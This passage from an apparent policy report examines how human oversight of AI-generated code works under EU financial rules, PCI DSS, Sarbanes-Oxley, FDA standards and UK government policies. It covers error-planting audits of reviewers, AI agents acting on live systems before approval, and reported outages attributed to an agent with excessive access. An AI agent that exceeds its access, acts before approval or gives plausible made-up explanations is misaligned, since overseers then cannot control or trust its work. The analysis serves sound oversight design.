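**Withholding doubtful outputs.** In the knee experiment, the researchers estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis for the riskiest 16 of the 200 scans would have prevented 42 per cent of the cases in which it misled someone, while losing only 3 per cent of those in which it helped. They calculated this from the existing results, without rerunning the experiment. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a later simulation, found that withholding outputs helps when people are better than the AI, but that showing everything is preferable when the AI is better.

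**Planting known errors.** An organisation can mix deliberately faulty outputs into the queue and count how many its reviewers find. Ordinary records are no substitute because, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) explains, careful approval and rubber-stamping look identical in a log that contains only "accept" or "reject". A log of review times would mainly expose extreme cases, such as the 1.2 seconds reported at Cigna.

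If reviewers found 30 of 50 planted errors, the organisation could estimate that they catch 60 per cent, give or take about 14 percentage points. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers more alert. In a queue of 10,000 outputs with 20 real errors, adding 50 outputs with planted errors raises the rate from one error in 500 outputs to about one in 144.

The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. A misspelled name would test very little if the system's usual mistake is leaving out a symptom. If a reviewer approves a planted error, the organisation must remove it before it reaches a patient or customer. The organisation should also include outputs known to be good, so that it can count wrongful rejections.

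Few of these remedies have much evidence behind them. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, an October 2026 survey of earlier reviews, found that the reviews generally recommended remedies without assessing how well they worked. Experience alone may not help. In an experiment described in a Parliament Magazine article, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm.

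## Rules on reviewing code before it goes live

Most of the rules on AI decisions do not cover code written by an AI system. Article 22 of the GDPR and its UK replacement restrict decisions about people, and code makes no such decisions until it runs. The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to a list of uses that does not include writing software. The US model risk guidance, SR 26-2, excludes ordinary deterministic software, which follows fixed rules and always gives the same answer for the same data.

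Whether generated code escapes the high-risk category depends on what the finished program does. If a bank uses a coding assistant to build a credit-scoring system, that system is high-risk no matter who wrote the code. Generated code can also add AI to a program that nobody planned as an AI system. Guidance from Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin's *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), gives the example of an application that connects to an outside AI model.

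Most AI-generated code is more routine and falls under older rules on change management, the procedure an organisation uses to request, test, approve and record changes to live software. These rules exist mainly to prevent fraud, security holes and outages, so they apply whether or not an AI system helped write the code.

### How a change reaches production

Suppose a bank charges customers €10 for paying late. It decides to waive the fee when the due date is a public holiday and the customer pays on the next working day. The change might reach production like this:

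1. An employee records what should change and why, usually in a ticketing system.
2. An engineer writes the code, with or without an AI assistant, in a copy of the program that customers do not use.
3. The engineer opens a pull request, a proposal that shows every line added or removed. A colleague reads it, then approves it or sends it back.
4. Automated tools scan the code and run tests, and the team may try the new version in an environment that resembles production.
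5. Someone with authority over releases approves the change, and a deployment tool copies it into production.
6. The team watches for problems, and restores the previous version if the change fails.

People check the change twice on this path. A colleague reads the pull request to judge whether the code is right. The person who approves the release decides whether the change may go live, and may look only at the ticket and the test results. A rule that requires "approval" therefore does not necessarily require anyone to read the code.

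### EU finance: tests and an independent approver

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs how financial firms manage technology risks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out the details in binding technical rules. Some smaller firms follow a simplified version, but banks and insurers generally must follow Articles 16 and 17 in full.

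Article 16(3) requires "source code reviews covering both static and dynamic testing". Static testing examines code without running it. In the late-fee example, a scanning tool might detect that the new code copies customers' account numbers into a log file that hundreds of employees can open.

In dynamic testing, a tester runs the program and observes what it does. The tester could enter a payment that was due on Friday 1 May, a public holiday, and arrived on Monday 4 May. If the program charges a late fee, the code probably checks for payment on the next calendar day instead of the next working day.

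Both kinds of test can miss a misunderstood requirement. Suppose the bank meant to include regional holidays, such as Corpus Christi in Bavaria, but the assistant used a list of national ones. The code has no security weakness, and it will pass every test that relies on the same list. Someone who knows the bank's policy and reads the code might see the problem at once.

The regulation does not specify whether a person has to review the code. Engineers often use "code review" to mean that a colleague reads the code, which would support requiring a person. But Article 16(3) defines the review by its tests, and the regulation's preamble describes reviewing source code "using both static and dynamic testing methods". So a bank can probably use tools for the review itself. It must then analyse any vulnerabilities and anomalies, adopt a plan to deal with them and monitor whether it carries out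 the plan.

The amount of testing depends on how critical the system is. Firms must also analyse code from suppliers and open-source projects before deployment, where feasible. So when an AI assistant adds an open-source package to a program, the bank has more to test than the lines in the pull request.

Article 16(9) extends these duties, in proportion to the risk, to systems developed outside the IT department. These used to be mostly spreadsheets and small databases, but BaFin points out that AI assistants can now let business departments build complex applications themselves. For example, an insurance claims team might generate a tool that sorts incoming claims by urgency. The team would need suitable skills, including in testing, even if none of its members had ever written a program.

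Article 17 requires firms to have "mechanisms to ensure the independence of the functions that approve changes" from those that request and implement them. The European Commission says in the preamble that this prevents conflicts of interest. For example, a product manager who promised customers a new fee rule by Friday should not decide whether it is ready, and neither should the engineer who built it.

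This duty covers all software changes, however small. A firm must also document the purpose, scope, timetable and expected outcome of each change, and have a way to abort it or recover if it fails. But the independent function does not have to read the code. If tools perform the review and a separate release team approves the change after seeing the results, a bank could arguably comply with both articles without any employee reading the code the assistant wrote.

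Firms can approve emergency changes after they go live. If a bank's payment system fails, for example, an engineer can install a repair under suitable safeguards, but the bank must have procedures to document, reassess and approve the repair afterwards. Until then, customers depend on code that the people responsible for approving it may not have seen.

BaFin's guidance of 18 December 2025 states that, in principle, the same rules apply to all code, whether people or machines create it. It identifies one extra difficulty with generated code, which is finding out whether the code calls AI functions that the user does not know about. BaFin suggests static analysis for this and, for additional security, deeper checks of whether the code is good, traceable and understandable.

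BaFin's guidance is voluntary and, by its own account, does not set supervisory expectations. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) also describes it as non-binding, but concludes that firms must fully embed AI systems in their existing governance and testing. These positions are compatible because the duty comes from DORA, so a German bank can ignore BaFin's suggestions on generated code but must still comply with Articles 16 and 17.

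### Card payments: when a scanner is enough

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), usually called PCI DSS, covers organisations that handle payment card data. It is an industry standard, not a statute, and card companies such as Visa and Mastercard impose it through contracts with banks, which pass it on to shops and other merchants.

Requirement 6.2.3 obliges an organisation to review its bespoke and custom software before release to find and correct potential security weaknesses. The review may be manual, automated or both, so not every change needs a manual review. If the organisation does review code manually before release, requirement 6.2.3.1 requires the reviewer to be someone other than the author.

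| | Automated review only | Manual review |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what examines the code? | A tool | Someone other than the author who knows code review and secure coding |
| Must management review and approve the code change? | No | Yes |
| Must an authorised party approve the change for production? | Yes | Yes |
| Must the organisation test the change? | Yes | Yes |

"Management" here can mean anyone with formal responsibility for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer. Manual review therefore involves at least an author, a reviewer and a third person who approves the code. Under this wording, an organisation that combines a scanner with human review would have to meet these conditions for the human part.

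PCI DSS thus requires an organisation to involve more people if it reviews its code manually than if it only scans it. This makes some sense as a safeguard against careless manual reviews, because fatigue and favouritism can affect human reviewers but not a scanner. The PCI Security Standards Council acknowledges that code review is tiring, and advises organisations to give reviewers small amounts at a time and monitor their workload. But the rule also allows an organisation to drop human review to save money and still comply.

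Organisations that choose a scanner still need documented approval by authorised parties under Requirement 6.5.1, and Requirement 6.5.4 separates roles between development and production so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. A very small business where one person does both jobs can achieve the same goal through other procedures that provide accountability, such as separate accounts for the two roles.

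Assessors look for evidence beyond a written policy. They examine recent changes, trace them to their approval records and interview staff. For manual reviews, they also check that the reviewer was not the author. An organisation that relies on a scanner would presumably have to show that it scanned the version it released and how it dealt with any weaknesses found.

The required code review covers only security, so it can miss other errors. If a shop's checkout program charges some customers twice, for example, a scanner may find no vulnerability, and a human reviewer looking only for vulnerabilities may have no reason to question the arithmetic.

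According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*, AI may create, test and deploy software, but the entire pipeline "should not be fully automated". The document also says that AI should not give management-level approvals, because it cannot accept responsibility. The Council's related article, *AI and Payments*, adds that an organisation relying on generated code needs to ensure it is secure as well as functional.

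The *AI Principles* use "human-in-the-loop" loosely, to mean that someone should be involved in and responsible for overseeing the process from end to end, but not necessarily approve each output. In an example about installing security patches, a responsible person could approve each system separately or give blanket approval, depending on the risk. With blanket approval, a person would be at most on the loop for any particular patch.

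The PCI Security Standards Council is revising its standards with AI in mind. Its *Request for Comments* on PCI DSS invited feedback from 3 June to 20 July on how the next version could support AI. Version 4.0.1 was still the published text for merchants when the consultation began. A separate *Request for Comments* (2026) covered a draft for software vendors, which adds material on AI in their development processes and is planned for publication in the second half of the year. In the accompanying *Request for Comments Instructions* (2026), the Council asked vendors how they use AI to generate software and whether the draft accommodates this.

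### Company accounts: keeping the author away from the release

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gives companies listed on US stock exchanges another reason to control software changes. It requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

The Act does not mention code review, but it affects programmers because software calculates many of the figures in the accounts. For example, if a retailer's program assigns each sale to December or January, a developer who could both change the program and release the new version could move sales into December to make the year look better. Separation of duties prevents this by requiring someone else to approve each change, so fraud would normally need two people.

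Auditors treat controls over program changes as part of a company's general IT controls. They might select 25 changes from the year and, for each one, ask for the request, the test results, the approval and the name of the person who released it. If the same developer wrote and released several changes without anyone else's approval, the auditors would investigate whether this could have led to a serious error in the accounts.

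These controls also save the auditor work. A program that calculated interest correctly in March will still do so in November unless someone changes it or its settings. Under certain conditions, US auditing standards therefore allow an auditor to rely on earlier tests of an automated calculation if the company controls changes well. If unapproved changes can reach production, the March test is weak evidence that the calculation is still correct in November.

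COSO's internal control framework, which most US companies use, lets management choose alternative controls where separating duties is impractical. For example, a company with two programmers might have its finance director check a monthly list of changes. If management finds a material weakness, one that creates a reasonable possibility that a serious misstatement would go unnoticed, it must disclose the weakness and cannot report that its controls are effective.

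This kind of control does not show that anyone understood the code, because the second person may check only that the request was genuine and the tests passed, without reading the program. It also covers only systems relevant to the financial statements, so an error in a bank's mobile app might fall outside it even if it affected a million customers.

### Medical software: more checks where failure could injure someone

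The FDA has separate rules for software in a medical device and for software that a manufacturer uses to make devices or run its quality system.

In February 2026, the FDA aligned its quality-system regulation, which covers device software, with ISO 13485, an international standard for device manufacturers. GMP Publishing's *FDA* had reported the change in advance. The standard requires manufacturers to review, verify and approve a design change before implementing it, and to validate it where appropriate. These steps do not necessarily include reading each line of code.

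The old US regulation required every formal design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. ISO 13485 instead refers to representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists. A manufacturer may still want such a reviewer, but the rules no longer explicitly require one.

IEC 62304, the main international standard for developing medical device software, goes further into how programmers work. It is voluntary, but the FDA recognises it, so manufacturers can use it to support their applications. It sorts software into three safety classes according to the harm that a failure could cause:

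- Class A software cannot cause injury.
- Class B software could cause an injury that is not serious.
- Class C software could cause death or serious injury.

For class B and C software, the manufacturer must verify each unit (a small, separate part of the program) against acceptance criteria. Class C software must meet additional criteria, for example on how it handles faults and values at the edge of the permitted range. In every class, the manufacturer may change controlled software only in response to an approved change request.

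Suppose an AI assistant writes the part of an infusion pump's software that converts micrograms to milligrams. An error there could deliver a thousand times the intended dose, so the software would be in class C under IEC 62304 unless something outside it prevented the harm. The manufacturer would have to verify the conversion, perhaps by testing it at zero, at the highest permitted dose and just above it, but the standard does not require a second programmer to read the code.

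The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance on how to check that factory and quality-system software is fit for its intended use. It replaced a version from September 2025 and recommends an approach that varies with risk. Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software* notes that the 2025 version gave more examples of how to tell "high process risk" features from others, and emphasised the least burdensome way of documenting the checks.

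Software that controls the temperature of a sterilising machine would normally be high-risk, because a failure could leave bacteria on a surgical instrument. A program that only collects data for later review would usually need lighter testing. This applies whether or not an AI system wrote the program.

The guidance replaced Section 6 of the FDA's 2002 principles on software validation, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes device production and quality system*. It did not change an earlier section on independent review. That section recommends such review, particularly for higher-risk software, because people find it extremely difficult to validate their own work. This nonbinding recommendation is the closest the FDA's general software guidance comes to requiring review by a second person.

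A hospital's software can fall outside all these rules. If a ward manager uses an AI assistant to write a program that assigns nurses to shifts, the program is neither a medical device nor used to make one. An EU bank would have to apply Article 16(9) to a comparable tool, but the FDA's rules would leave any review to the hospital, even if a bug could leave a ward without a nurse qualified to give chemotherapy.

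### Government: a person named in the standard

The Home Office standard is much more explicit in requiring a qualified person to approve AI-assisted code before it reaches production. The department defines "teams" as human teams and treats AI systems as tools, so one coding assistant cannot approve another's work. The team remains fully accountable and needs to be confident that it understands the code and can vouch for its security and maintainability.

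AI-assisted changes must be marked, and the department suggests doing this by adding "[AI-assisted]" to the short description saved with the change and a note to the pull request. If the department later discovered that an assistant kept making the same security mistake, it could search for the marked changes and check them first.

The marks may become less useful as more engineers use AI, because if almost every change carries the same mark, it won't show whether AI wrote half a line or an entire program. The standard sets no minimum amount of AI-written code, so it appears to cover even a single line that an assistant completed. In May, the Home Office (2026) listed automatic completion among the main ways its teams use AI, alongside agents that create software and trials in which an assistant writes code from a specification on its own.

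In the department's suggested pull request note, parts of the change "have been reviewed and amended by the author". This also weakens the case for reading the standard as requiring an independent reviewer, because the author is the one checking the assistant's work, whereas a manual review under PCI DSS needs somebody else. The note does not rule out another reviewer, and many teams probably use one anyway.

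Teams must test every AI-assisted change under the department's existing engineering standards before they merge or deploy it, even if a reviewer has approved it. They must apply the same security checks as for human-written code and assess the risks of any outside software package the assistant adds. They must also plan for failures that are not obvious at first, including how to detect and recover from them.

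AI can also help with the review. According to the May page, some Home Office engineers use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to review code and pass its comments to a supervising engineer. This is compatible with the standard as long as a qualified person still approves the code. Copilot also helped produce the standard, according to a note on the standard's page.

The Ministry of Justice's *Engineering AI Governance Framework* puts more emphasis on approving the tool. The Technical Design Authority must sign off any new AI system, model or tool before launch. Once a coding assistant is approved, its users "must carefully review AI-generated outputs for accuracy", so the person who asked for the code must also check it. The framework does not require engineers to label generated code or someone else to approve each change, though the department's ordinary engineering rules may.

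The framework also has a "human in the loop" principle, which requires a named person to be accountable for an AI model's performance, decisions and compliance. For critical applications, an expert should review a sample of the AI system's outputs during testing. An engineer could meet the accountability principle even if no independent person read the generated code before it went live.

The Ministry of Justice (2025) announced the framework with a quote from its chief engineer, Lewis Wilson, who called AI the next chapter in building software, after compilers and other tools. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run, and engineers rarely read the result. They can usually trust it because a compiler follows fixed rules and the programmer can review the original code. A coding assistant may turn the same request into different programs on different days,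 so reviewing the request is a poor substitute for reviewing the code. The ministry's duty to check outputs reflects this difference better than Wilson's comparison does.

### Which rules name a person

The table shows what each text explicitly mentions. Even if a rule mentions only a test, people may still need to design the test or act on its results.

| Rule | Status | A human to review code? | An independent function? | A test? |
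|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU finance, Article 16(3) | Law | No | No | Static and dynamic |
| EU finance, Article 17 | Law | No | Yes, to approve changes | Yes |
| BaFin guidance | Guidance | No | Refers to the EU rule | Suggests static analysis of generated code |
| PCI DSS, automated review | Contract | No, but an authorised party approves the change | Separate roles for development and production | Yes |
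| PCI DSS, manual review | Contract | Yes, someone other than the author, plus management | Separate roles for development and production | Yes |
| PCI *AI Principles* | Guidance | No, but a person oversees the whole process | No | Validation of the AI system |
| US company accounts | Law, applied through control frameworks | No | Usually, through separation of duties | Usually |
| ISO 13485, through FDA rules | Law | No | No | Verification, and validation where appropriate |
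| IEC 62304 | Voluntary standard | No | No | Verification that varies with safety class |
| FDA software assurance | Guidance | No | No | Varies with risk |
| Home Office | Internal standard | Yes, suitably qualified people | No | Yes |
| Ministry of Justice | Internal framework | Yes, the tool's user | Only to approve new AI systems and tools | For AI systems, not each piece of generated code |

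## Where AI code generation conflicts with the rules

Few of the rules on software changes require a person to read the code. Many organisations have someone read it anyway, because engineers have long treated a colleague's review as part of the job. So when AI makes review harder, the conflict is sometimes with the wording of a rule and sometimes only with this custom. An organisation can change the custom on its own, but not an EU regulation or its contract with a card company.

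AI writes 75 per cent of new code at Google, up from 25 per cent in October 2024, and developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, writes that her team's bottleneck moved "from writing code to reviewing and integrating it".

### More code than people can read

APRA found that the volume and speed of AI-assisted development were straining large Australian financial firms' controls on changes and releases, though its letter gives no figures.

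Suppose a bank has 20 engineers who each make 10 changes a week, and the average change is 150 lines long. A colleague reads every line once, at 300 lines an hour. AI assistants then triple the engineers' output.

| | Before | Output tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a week | 200 | 600 |
| Lines a week | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| Weekly reading per engineer, one reviewer per change | 5 hours | 15 hours |
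| Weekly reading per engineer, two reviewers per change | 10 hours | 30 hours |
| Time per change if each engineer still reads for 5 hours | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |

Fifteen hours is 40 per cent of a 37.5-hour week. The engineers might have that time, since they now write less code, but few of them took the job to spend two days a week reading it. To finish in five hours, they would have to read 900 lines an hour. Smart Bear, a company that sold code review software, studied 2,500 reviews at Cisco and reported in 2006 that people who read faster than about 450 lines an hour usually found fewer faults per line than average.

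The example may be too optimistic in assuming that changes stay the same size. For *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineers' work, analysed data from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests, but their average pull request was 154 per cent larger and review took 91 per cent longer. These are correlations, and teams that adopt AI early may also differ in other ways.

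EU law requires banks to review source code, but testing tools can probably do this, so the 15 hours of reading are mostly a matter of custom. A shop that takes card payments can also choose a scanner instead of a human reviewer. APRA expects "robust security testing" of AI-generated code and software libraries, and does not ask for a person to read them. But it found gaps in what firms' security tests covered, so a bank that stops reading code cannot assume its tests will catch the problems its readers used to find.

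The Home Office's wording does restrict AI code generation, because it requires a qualified person to approve all AI-assisted output. If a team there triples its output, it has to find more hours for review or approve code that nobody has read properly.

As worded, Article 17 of the European Commission's technical rules requires EU banks to get independent approval for every change, so the bank in the example would need 600 approvals a week. At five minutes each, they would take 50 hours, up from about 17. The bank could approve 30 changes together as one release, but if the release failed, the team would have to work out which change caused the failure.

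### How often agents' code needs a person

Whether reviewing AI-generated code is worth the time depends on how much is wrong with it. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8 per cent of them, against 91 per cent of comparable pull requests by humans. They merged about 55 per cent of the accepted ones, or roughly 46 per cent of all the Claude Code pull requests, without further changes.

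Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) collected more than 456,000 pull requests by five agents for *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering*. They too found that projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. One developer submitted as many pull requests in three days with an agent as in the previous three years, which would be a lot for a volunteer maintainer to read.

An acceptance rate doesn't show whether reviewers were right. CodeRabbit (2025) tried to count faults directly in its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report*. It compared 470 open-source pull requests and found an average of 10.8 issues in those written with AI, against 6.5 in the others. CodeRabbit sells an AI code review tool, so it has an interest in finding problems.

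These studies used agents from 2025, and today's are much better. The most recent evidence comes from AI developers. In October 2026, about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has automated some parts of the company's AI research but that "humans remain involved".

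That share may already be falling. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported on 29 November that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, thinks AI's help in building its successors is a major factor in recent progress.

The 88 per cent figure suggests that about 12 per cent of changes needed no human guidance while the AI was writing them. At the bank in the example, that would be 72 changes a week, and the reviewer might be the first person to think about how any of them works. The figure doesn't measure how many changes were reviewed, because an engineer can correct an agent's plan halfway through without ever reading the finished code, and someone may carefully read a change that needed no steering.

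Agents' reliability also varies widely between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete without help 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. A bank that has seen an agent write a hundred good web forms has therefore learned little about how well the agent would rewrite its payment system.

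### Vouching for code nobody wrote

A Home Office team must understand its code well enough to vouch for it. Before AI, a team gained much of this understanding by writing the code, and a reviewer who was puzzled by a line could ask its author.

She can ask an agent too, and will usually get a clear answer. But the agent may be making up a plausible reason afterwards, and a fluent wrong explanation could be worse than none. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the most important product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program relates to the world and why it has the form it does. He thought that documents could not fully replace this understanding, and that a program effectively dies when the people who have it leave. On that view, a program is dead from the start if a team merges an agent's code without studying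 it, because nobody on the team understands it.

Naur's argument seems too broad, though, because banks have run for decades on code that nobody there wrote, including open-source libraries, suppliers' products and programs whose authors retired in the 1990s. Their engineers vouch for this code on other grounds, such as years of use, tests and a supplier who can answer questions. Newly generated code has no history of use and no supplier who knows it, but it can be tested.

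How much a team needs to understand probably depends on what it is vouching for. An engineer who vouches that the late-fee change charges the right customers needs to know the bank's policy and be able to predict what the code will do. A manager could test this by asking her, before she runs it, what happens to a Bavarian customer whose payment falls due on Corpus Christi. Vouching that the code is maintainable requires knowing it well enough to change it next year, possibly without the same agent.

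The Home Office's wording is unusual. EU financial law doesn't require anyone to understand the code, and neither does PCI DSS if a scanner reviews it. For most firms, then, having someone understand every program is only a custom, but a sensible one, because someone will have to fix the program when it breaks.

Auditors have a similar problem. APRA found that audit and risk teams lacked skills, which was particularly evident where AI had helped generate code. An engineer may sincerely vouch for a program that the auditor has no good way to check.

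### One party or two

Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent to write a late-fee change, then reads and approves the result. Whether this counts as two parties depends on which roles the rule separates.

Article 17 separates approving a change from requesting or implementing it. The engineer is therefore not independent, whether she implemented the change using the agent as a tool or requested it from the agent as the implementer.

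PCI DSS is less clear, because its rule on manual review requires the reviewer to be someone other than the code's author. If the AI agent counts as the author, the engineer who instructed it could review the code. That reading defeats the purpose of independent review. If she wrongly assumed that all public holidays are national when she wrote the instruction, she will probably make the same assumption when she reads the code. The PCI Security Standards Council's position that AI cannot accept responsibility also supports treating her as the author.

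Falsifying company accounts would normally require a second person's cooperation, and an AI agent is a poor substitute for that safeguard. A developer who wants to move January's sales into December can tell the agent that the change corrects a date error. The agent might refuse an obviously dishonest request, but no auditor would rely on that.

| Rule | May the engineer who instructed the agent approve its code? | May a second AI approve it? |
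|---|---|---|
| EU finance, Article 17 | No | Not settled |
| PCI DSS | Arguably, as manual reviewer, but not as the management approver | It can serve as the automated review, but an authorised party must approve the change |
| US company accounts | Usually not, without another control | Depends on whether management and the auditor accept the control |
| Home Office | Yes, if suitably qualified | No |

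The EU entry on a second AI is unsettled because the European Commission referred to independent "functions" rather than people. Solvency II, the EU's main law on insurers, defines a function as "an internal capacity to undertake practical tasks", which software could arguably provide. That definition comes from a different law, but it shows that "function" need not mean a person.

The idea has some merit, because the separation is meant to prevent conflicts of interest and an AI reviewer has no financial stake in releasing the fee change by Friday. The arrangement would be independent in the organisational sense if the release team chose the reviewing AI and wrote its instructions, and the developers could not alter either, but not if the engineer who ran the coding agent also configured the reviewer.

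Two AI systems can still make the same mistake when different departments run them, especially if both use the same underlying model. A reviewing AI might interpret "public holiday" the same way the coding agent did. A function also has to answer to the supervisor when it approves something it shouldn't have. The safest reading for a bank is that the release team is the function and the second AI is one of its tools, so that a named person remains responsible for what the tool approves. That person doesn't need to read every change, but would struggle to defend an approval process they had never tested.

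### Patches that cannot wait

A patch is a software fix, often for a security hole. Once a supplier publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the hole, then attack anyone who has not installed the patch. AI makes this comparison faster.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than novel, and thought that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. Prompt patching is a large part of that practice, but APRA had found in April that firms' patching timetables did not consistently match the speed of the threat. Firms were also using AI to find their own weaknesses, but struggled to repair them as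 quickly as they found them.

Article 17 of the European Commission's rules lets firms approve emergency changes, expressly including patches and temporary workarounds, after making them, so the delay cannot simply be blamed on approval rules.

Suppose a bank learns on a Friday night that attackers are exploiting a security flaw in its payment service. An AI agent writes a patch in ten minutes. The engineer on duty runs the most important tests, saves the current version so that she can restore it, installs the patch and watches for failed payments. On Monday, independent reviewers examine what she did and may approve the patch, ask for a better one or have it removed.

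The wording therefore doesn't prevent a fast repair. A bank that waits for Monday's approval meeting before installing the patch is following its own custom. The Home Office's rule does require approval first, but one qualified engineer can give it within minutes. PCI DSS allows a month to install patches for critical vulnerabilities, far longer than a competent attacker needs to exploit them.

Banks could end up using the emergency procedure in place of the ordinary one, because Article 17 neither defines an emergency nor sets a deadline for the later approval. If AI tools find ten serious vulnerabilities a week, a bank might treat every patch as an emergency and approve them all in a batch weeks later. Approval is also easier to give once a patch is running, since three days without complaints make it look safe even if it has stopped recording some transactions. A supervisor could look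 for these problems by asking what share of changes a bank classes as emergencies, how long they wait for approval and how often the independent function objects to one.

### Code that runs before anyone can approve it

All of these rules depend on code being written first and released later. An agent can do both within a single task. Suppose an employee asks an agent to find out why 300 customers paid twice and to refund them. The agent writes and runs a short program to search the payment records, then writes and runs a second one to issue the refunds. The task takes four minutes, and the agent discards both programs at the end without creating a pull request or a release for anyone to approve.

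The first program may be harmless if it only reads records, but the second, the refund program, moves money. An output is deployed when it starts to have effect, so the refund program was deployed as soon as it ran.

The Home Office's rule applies most clearly to this case, because it requires approval for any AI-assisted output that reaches production, which includes a program that acts on live records. A person would have to approve each program before the agent ran it. An agent that writes 40 programs in an afternoon would need 40 approvals, and the reviewer would soon be approving them out of habit.

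PCI DSS requires custom software to be reviewed before release. If the refund program ran on live payment systems, an assessor would have good reason to consider it released, even if the organisation argued otherwise.

Under the EU rules, Article 17 covers changes to software, hardware, firmware, systems and security parameters, but doesn't mention data. The refund program changed customers' balances but not the bank's software, so the bank could argue that this wasn't a change under Article 17. Article 16 requires banks to test and approve all systems before use, but it is doubtful whether a program that exists for eight seconds is a "system". The agent itself certainly looks like one, so the more natural reading is that the bank must test and approve the agent, including what it may do, before anyone uses it on live records.

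Banks already handle a similar problem with database administrators, who have always been able to change live records by typing a command. Rather than hold a release meeting for each command, banks limit who may do this and keep a log. The European Commission's rules support this approach, since they require firms to log system activity and uniquely identify the people and systems that access their information. But APRA found that firms had not yet adapted their identity and access controls to AI agents. If an agent works through an employee's account, the log will record, for example, that the employee issued 300 refunds in four minutes, and an investigator may not be able to tell which decisions were hers.

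Amazon disputed a Financial Times report that its AI coding tool, Kiro, had caused two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", as The Stack recounts. Amazon replied that there had been only one outage, in December 2025, which affected a single service in one of its 39 regions. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*.

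The two accounts differ little, since an agent with too much access can do damage whether the blame is put on the agent or the access. Amazon's remedy was "mandatory peer review for production access", but The Stack points out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. If it does, a colleague would check what an agent can access before the task begins, which is possible even when nobody could check the code in time.

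### Amazon's outages

A larger dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes one that lasted six hours and kept shoppers from paying, seeing prices or opening their accounts.

According to the Financial Times, an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone removed the reference before the meeting where managers were to discuss it. The newspaper also reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, planned to have more senior engineers sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*).

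Amazon rejects much of this. It says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the mistake spread further than Amazon's systems should have allowed. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI.

Amazon apparently tightened its rules for everyone. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems that requires engineers to document each change and get two reviews before deployment. This is compatible with Amazon's denial, because the rules apply to all changes and don't single out AI. Treadwell called such measures "controlled friction", according to CNBC.

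Senior sign-off would take up a lot of senior engineers' time if a company did adopt it. Suppose five of the 20 engineers in the earlier example are senior and must read everything the other 15 write. Before AI, that takes each of them 15 hours a week. Once output triples, it takes 45 hours, which is more than their working week.

It might not have prevented the incident Amazon describes either. The engineer took advice from an AI tool but may have written the change by hand, and might not have thought to label it as AI-assisted. A senior colleague would have caught the mistake only by knowing that the wiki was out of date. Experienced staff are more likely to know this, but they would have to remember it, because the code would not show it.

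### Whether review was ever thorough

One reply to all these worries is that code review was already shallow and AI has only exposed the problem. Amazon's experience gives this some support. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* reports that Amazon's internal documents attributed some failures to basic safeguards that were missing or that engineers had bypassed, such as a requirement for two people to authorise a code change. Those failures don't show that AI made the two-person rule impractical, because Amazon had not been enforcing it.

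Older research suggests the same. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) found that developers and managers at Microsoft named finding defects as the main reason for code review. Only about 14 per cent of the review comments in the sample concerned defects, and most of those were small logical errors. Reviewers more often suggested ways to make the code tidier, and much of the benefit came from colleagues learning what was in the program.

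Review at Google was quick even before AI. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski et al., 2018) reported that the median change there was 24 lines long, that most changes had a single reviewer and that the median developer spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing. This worked well for small changes by authors who knew what they had written, but an agent's pull request can be enormous and has no such author.

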